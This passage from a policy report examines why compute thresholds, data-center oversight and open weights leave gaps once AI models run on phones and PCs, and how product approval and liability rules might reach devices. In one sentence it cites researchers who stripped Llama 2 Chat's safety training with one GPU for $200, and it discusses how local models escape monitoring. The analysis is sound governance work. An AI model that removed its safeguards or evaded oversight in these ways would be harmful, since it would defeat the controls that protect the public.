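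Inspectors would also track new AI chips from the factory onward. Scher and colleagues think these chips would be easy to tell from phone chips because they have large amounts of HBM and matrix-multiplication units. However, phone NPUs already have matrix-multiplication units, and if phones adopted mobile HBM, their chips would differ from AI chips on these two features only in degree.

The treaty would not stop people from running models they already have. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall published weights, so they would ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ operations. Much less computing can be enough to remove a model's safety training. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200.

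### How efficiency spreads capabilities

Any fixed limit on computing weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over three years at that rate, one RTX 5090 could do enough arithmetic to match a training result that now takes 16 H100s, and after six years one phone could. Memory limits would still make training on a phone impractical, but the trend explains why the treaty also restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

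Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this process in two steps:

**performance = fₐ(fₕ(money spent))**

Here fₕ converts money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while fₐ converts operations into model performance and improves with better algorithms. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. Over those four years, chips that double in value for money every two years would cut the cost by a factor of 4, and algorithms that halve the required computing every nine months would cut it by a factor of about 40. Combined, they would cut it 160-fold, which is close to the actual fall.

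These improvements have two effects. More people can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The largest spenders can also train better models than before (the performance effect), so they usually stay ahead. Smaller developers catch up only when a task has a ceiling beyond which improvement hardly matters. The Stanford chat results suggest that everyday chat may be near such a ceiling.

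When a company publishes a model's weights, the owner of a gaming PC doesn't have to wait for training to become affordable, because the company has already paid for it. Pilz and colleagues consider this kind of spread irreversible.

### What regulators lose when inference moves to devices

A cloud company can log a suspicious request, suspend the customer and replace an unsafe model for everyone at once. When a model runs on a personal device, the owner is also the operator, the model can work without an internet connection, and no record has to leave the machine. To supervise this use, a regulator would have to monitor billions of people's private computers rather than a few companies.

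Open weights remove the developer's control as well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after people download a model, its developer can't observe how they use or modify it. Watermarks in a model's output, or fingerprints that identify modified copies, might help investigators, but they are harder to maintain when the user controls the model. Developers can still publish an acceptable-use policy, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls such a policy "a document, not a control".

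In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) concludes that policies focused on large amounts of computing leave serious security gaps, because small models on consumer devices now have capabilities that once required frontier systems. The gaps are less serious for harms that require the newest model or a large amount of inference.

### What still depends on data centers

Somebody has to train a model before a device can run it. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for regulating development, since copies already in use are so hard to find. Their argument is convincing for the large models from which developers distill smaller ones, but weaker for the small models themselves. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen H100s could train the 3-billion-parameter phone model in about 200 days, so a company of modest size could do it without a large data center. Regulating development also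 does not affect weights that are already public.

Local models also lag behind frontier models, so dangerous capabilities should appear first in systems that regulators can monitor. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this time to test those systems and prepare defenses. With a lag of 6 to 12 months, they would have to work quickly. Some capabilities are dangerous even when better models exist, and the lag only delays their arrival in local models.

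Large agent workloads are a more lasting reason to regulate data centers, because anyone who wants to run thousands of agents continuously will need servers. Sastry and colleagues think regulators could still identify the largest users of inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) likewise describes heavy inference as an opportunity to check customers, but warns that distillation moves some of it to private hardware. Identifying or checking large users would not address harms that require only a few answers from a small model.

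### Rules that reach devices through the product

Apple, Google and Microsoft choose most of the models built into phones and PCs, and they can replace a model through a software update. A regulator can therefore influence which models run on hundreds of millions of devices by dealing with a few companies.

China's 2023 rules require many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. On July 15, 2026, the country's internet regulator listed Apple's on-device AI among the approved services, along with services from Huawei and Xiaomi, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. The Chinese version uses Alibaba's Qwen models. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reports that Baidu is also a partner.

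Apple first announced these features in 2024. Tate (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* that they were still unavailable in mainland China in mid-October 2026, despite further clearance for Alibaba's models. The regulator could keep them off people's phones without tracking chips or reading prompts because Apple wanted to sell there legally. The delay also gave Chinese phone makers a head start, and China's rules restrict political content as well as unsafe products, so the case shows how far product approval can reach rather than how other governments should use it.

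Liability rules could influence the same companies without requiring prior approval. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A commercial supplier can be liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not at fault. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes similar responsibility for companies that distribute open-weight models commercially. Such liability would give phone makers and app stores a reason to test the models they supply, but it would have little effect on people who share weights for free.

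Product rules also miss models that owners install themselves. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, so a person in China with a suitable laptop can download one and run it without Apple's software or the safeguards that the regulator approved.
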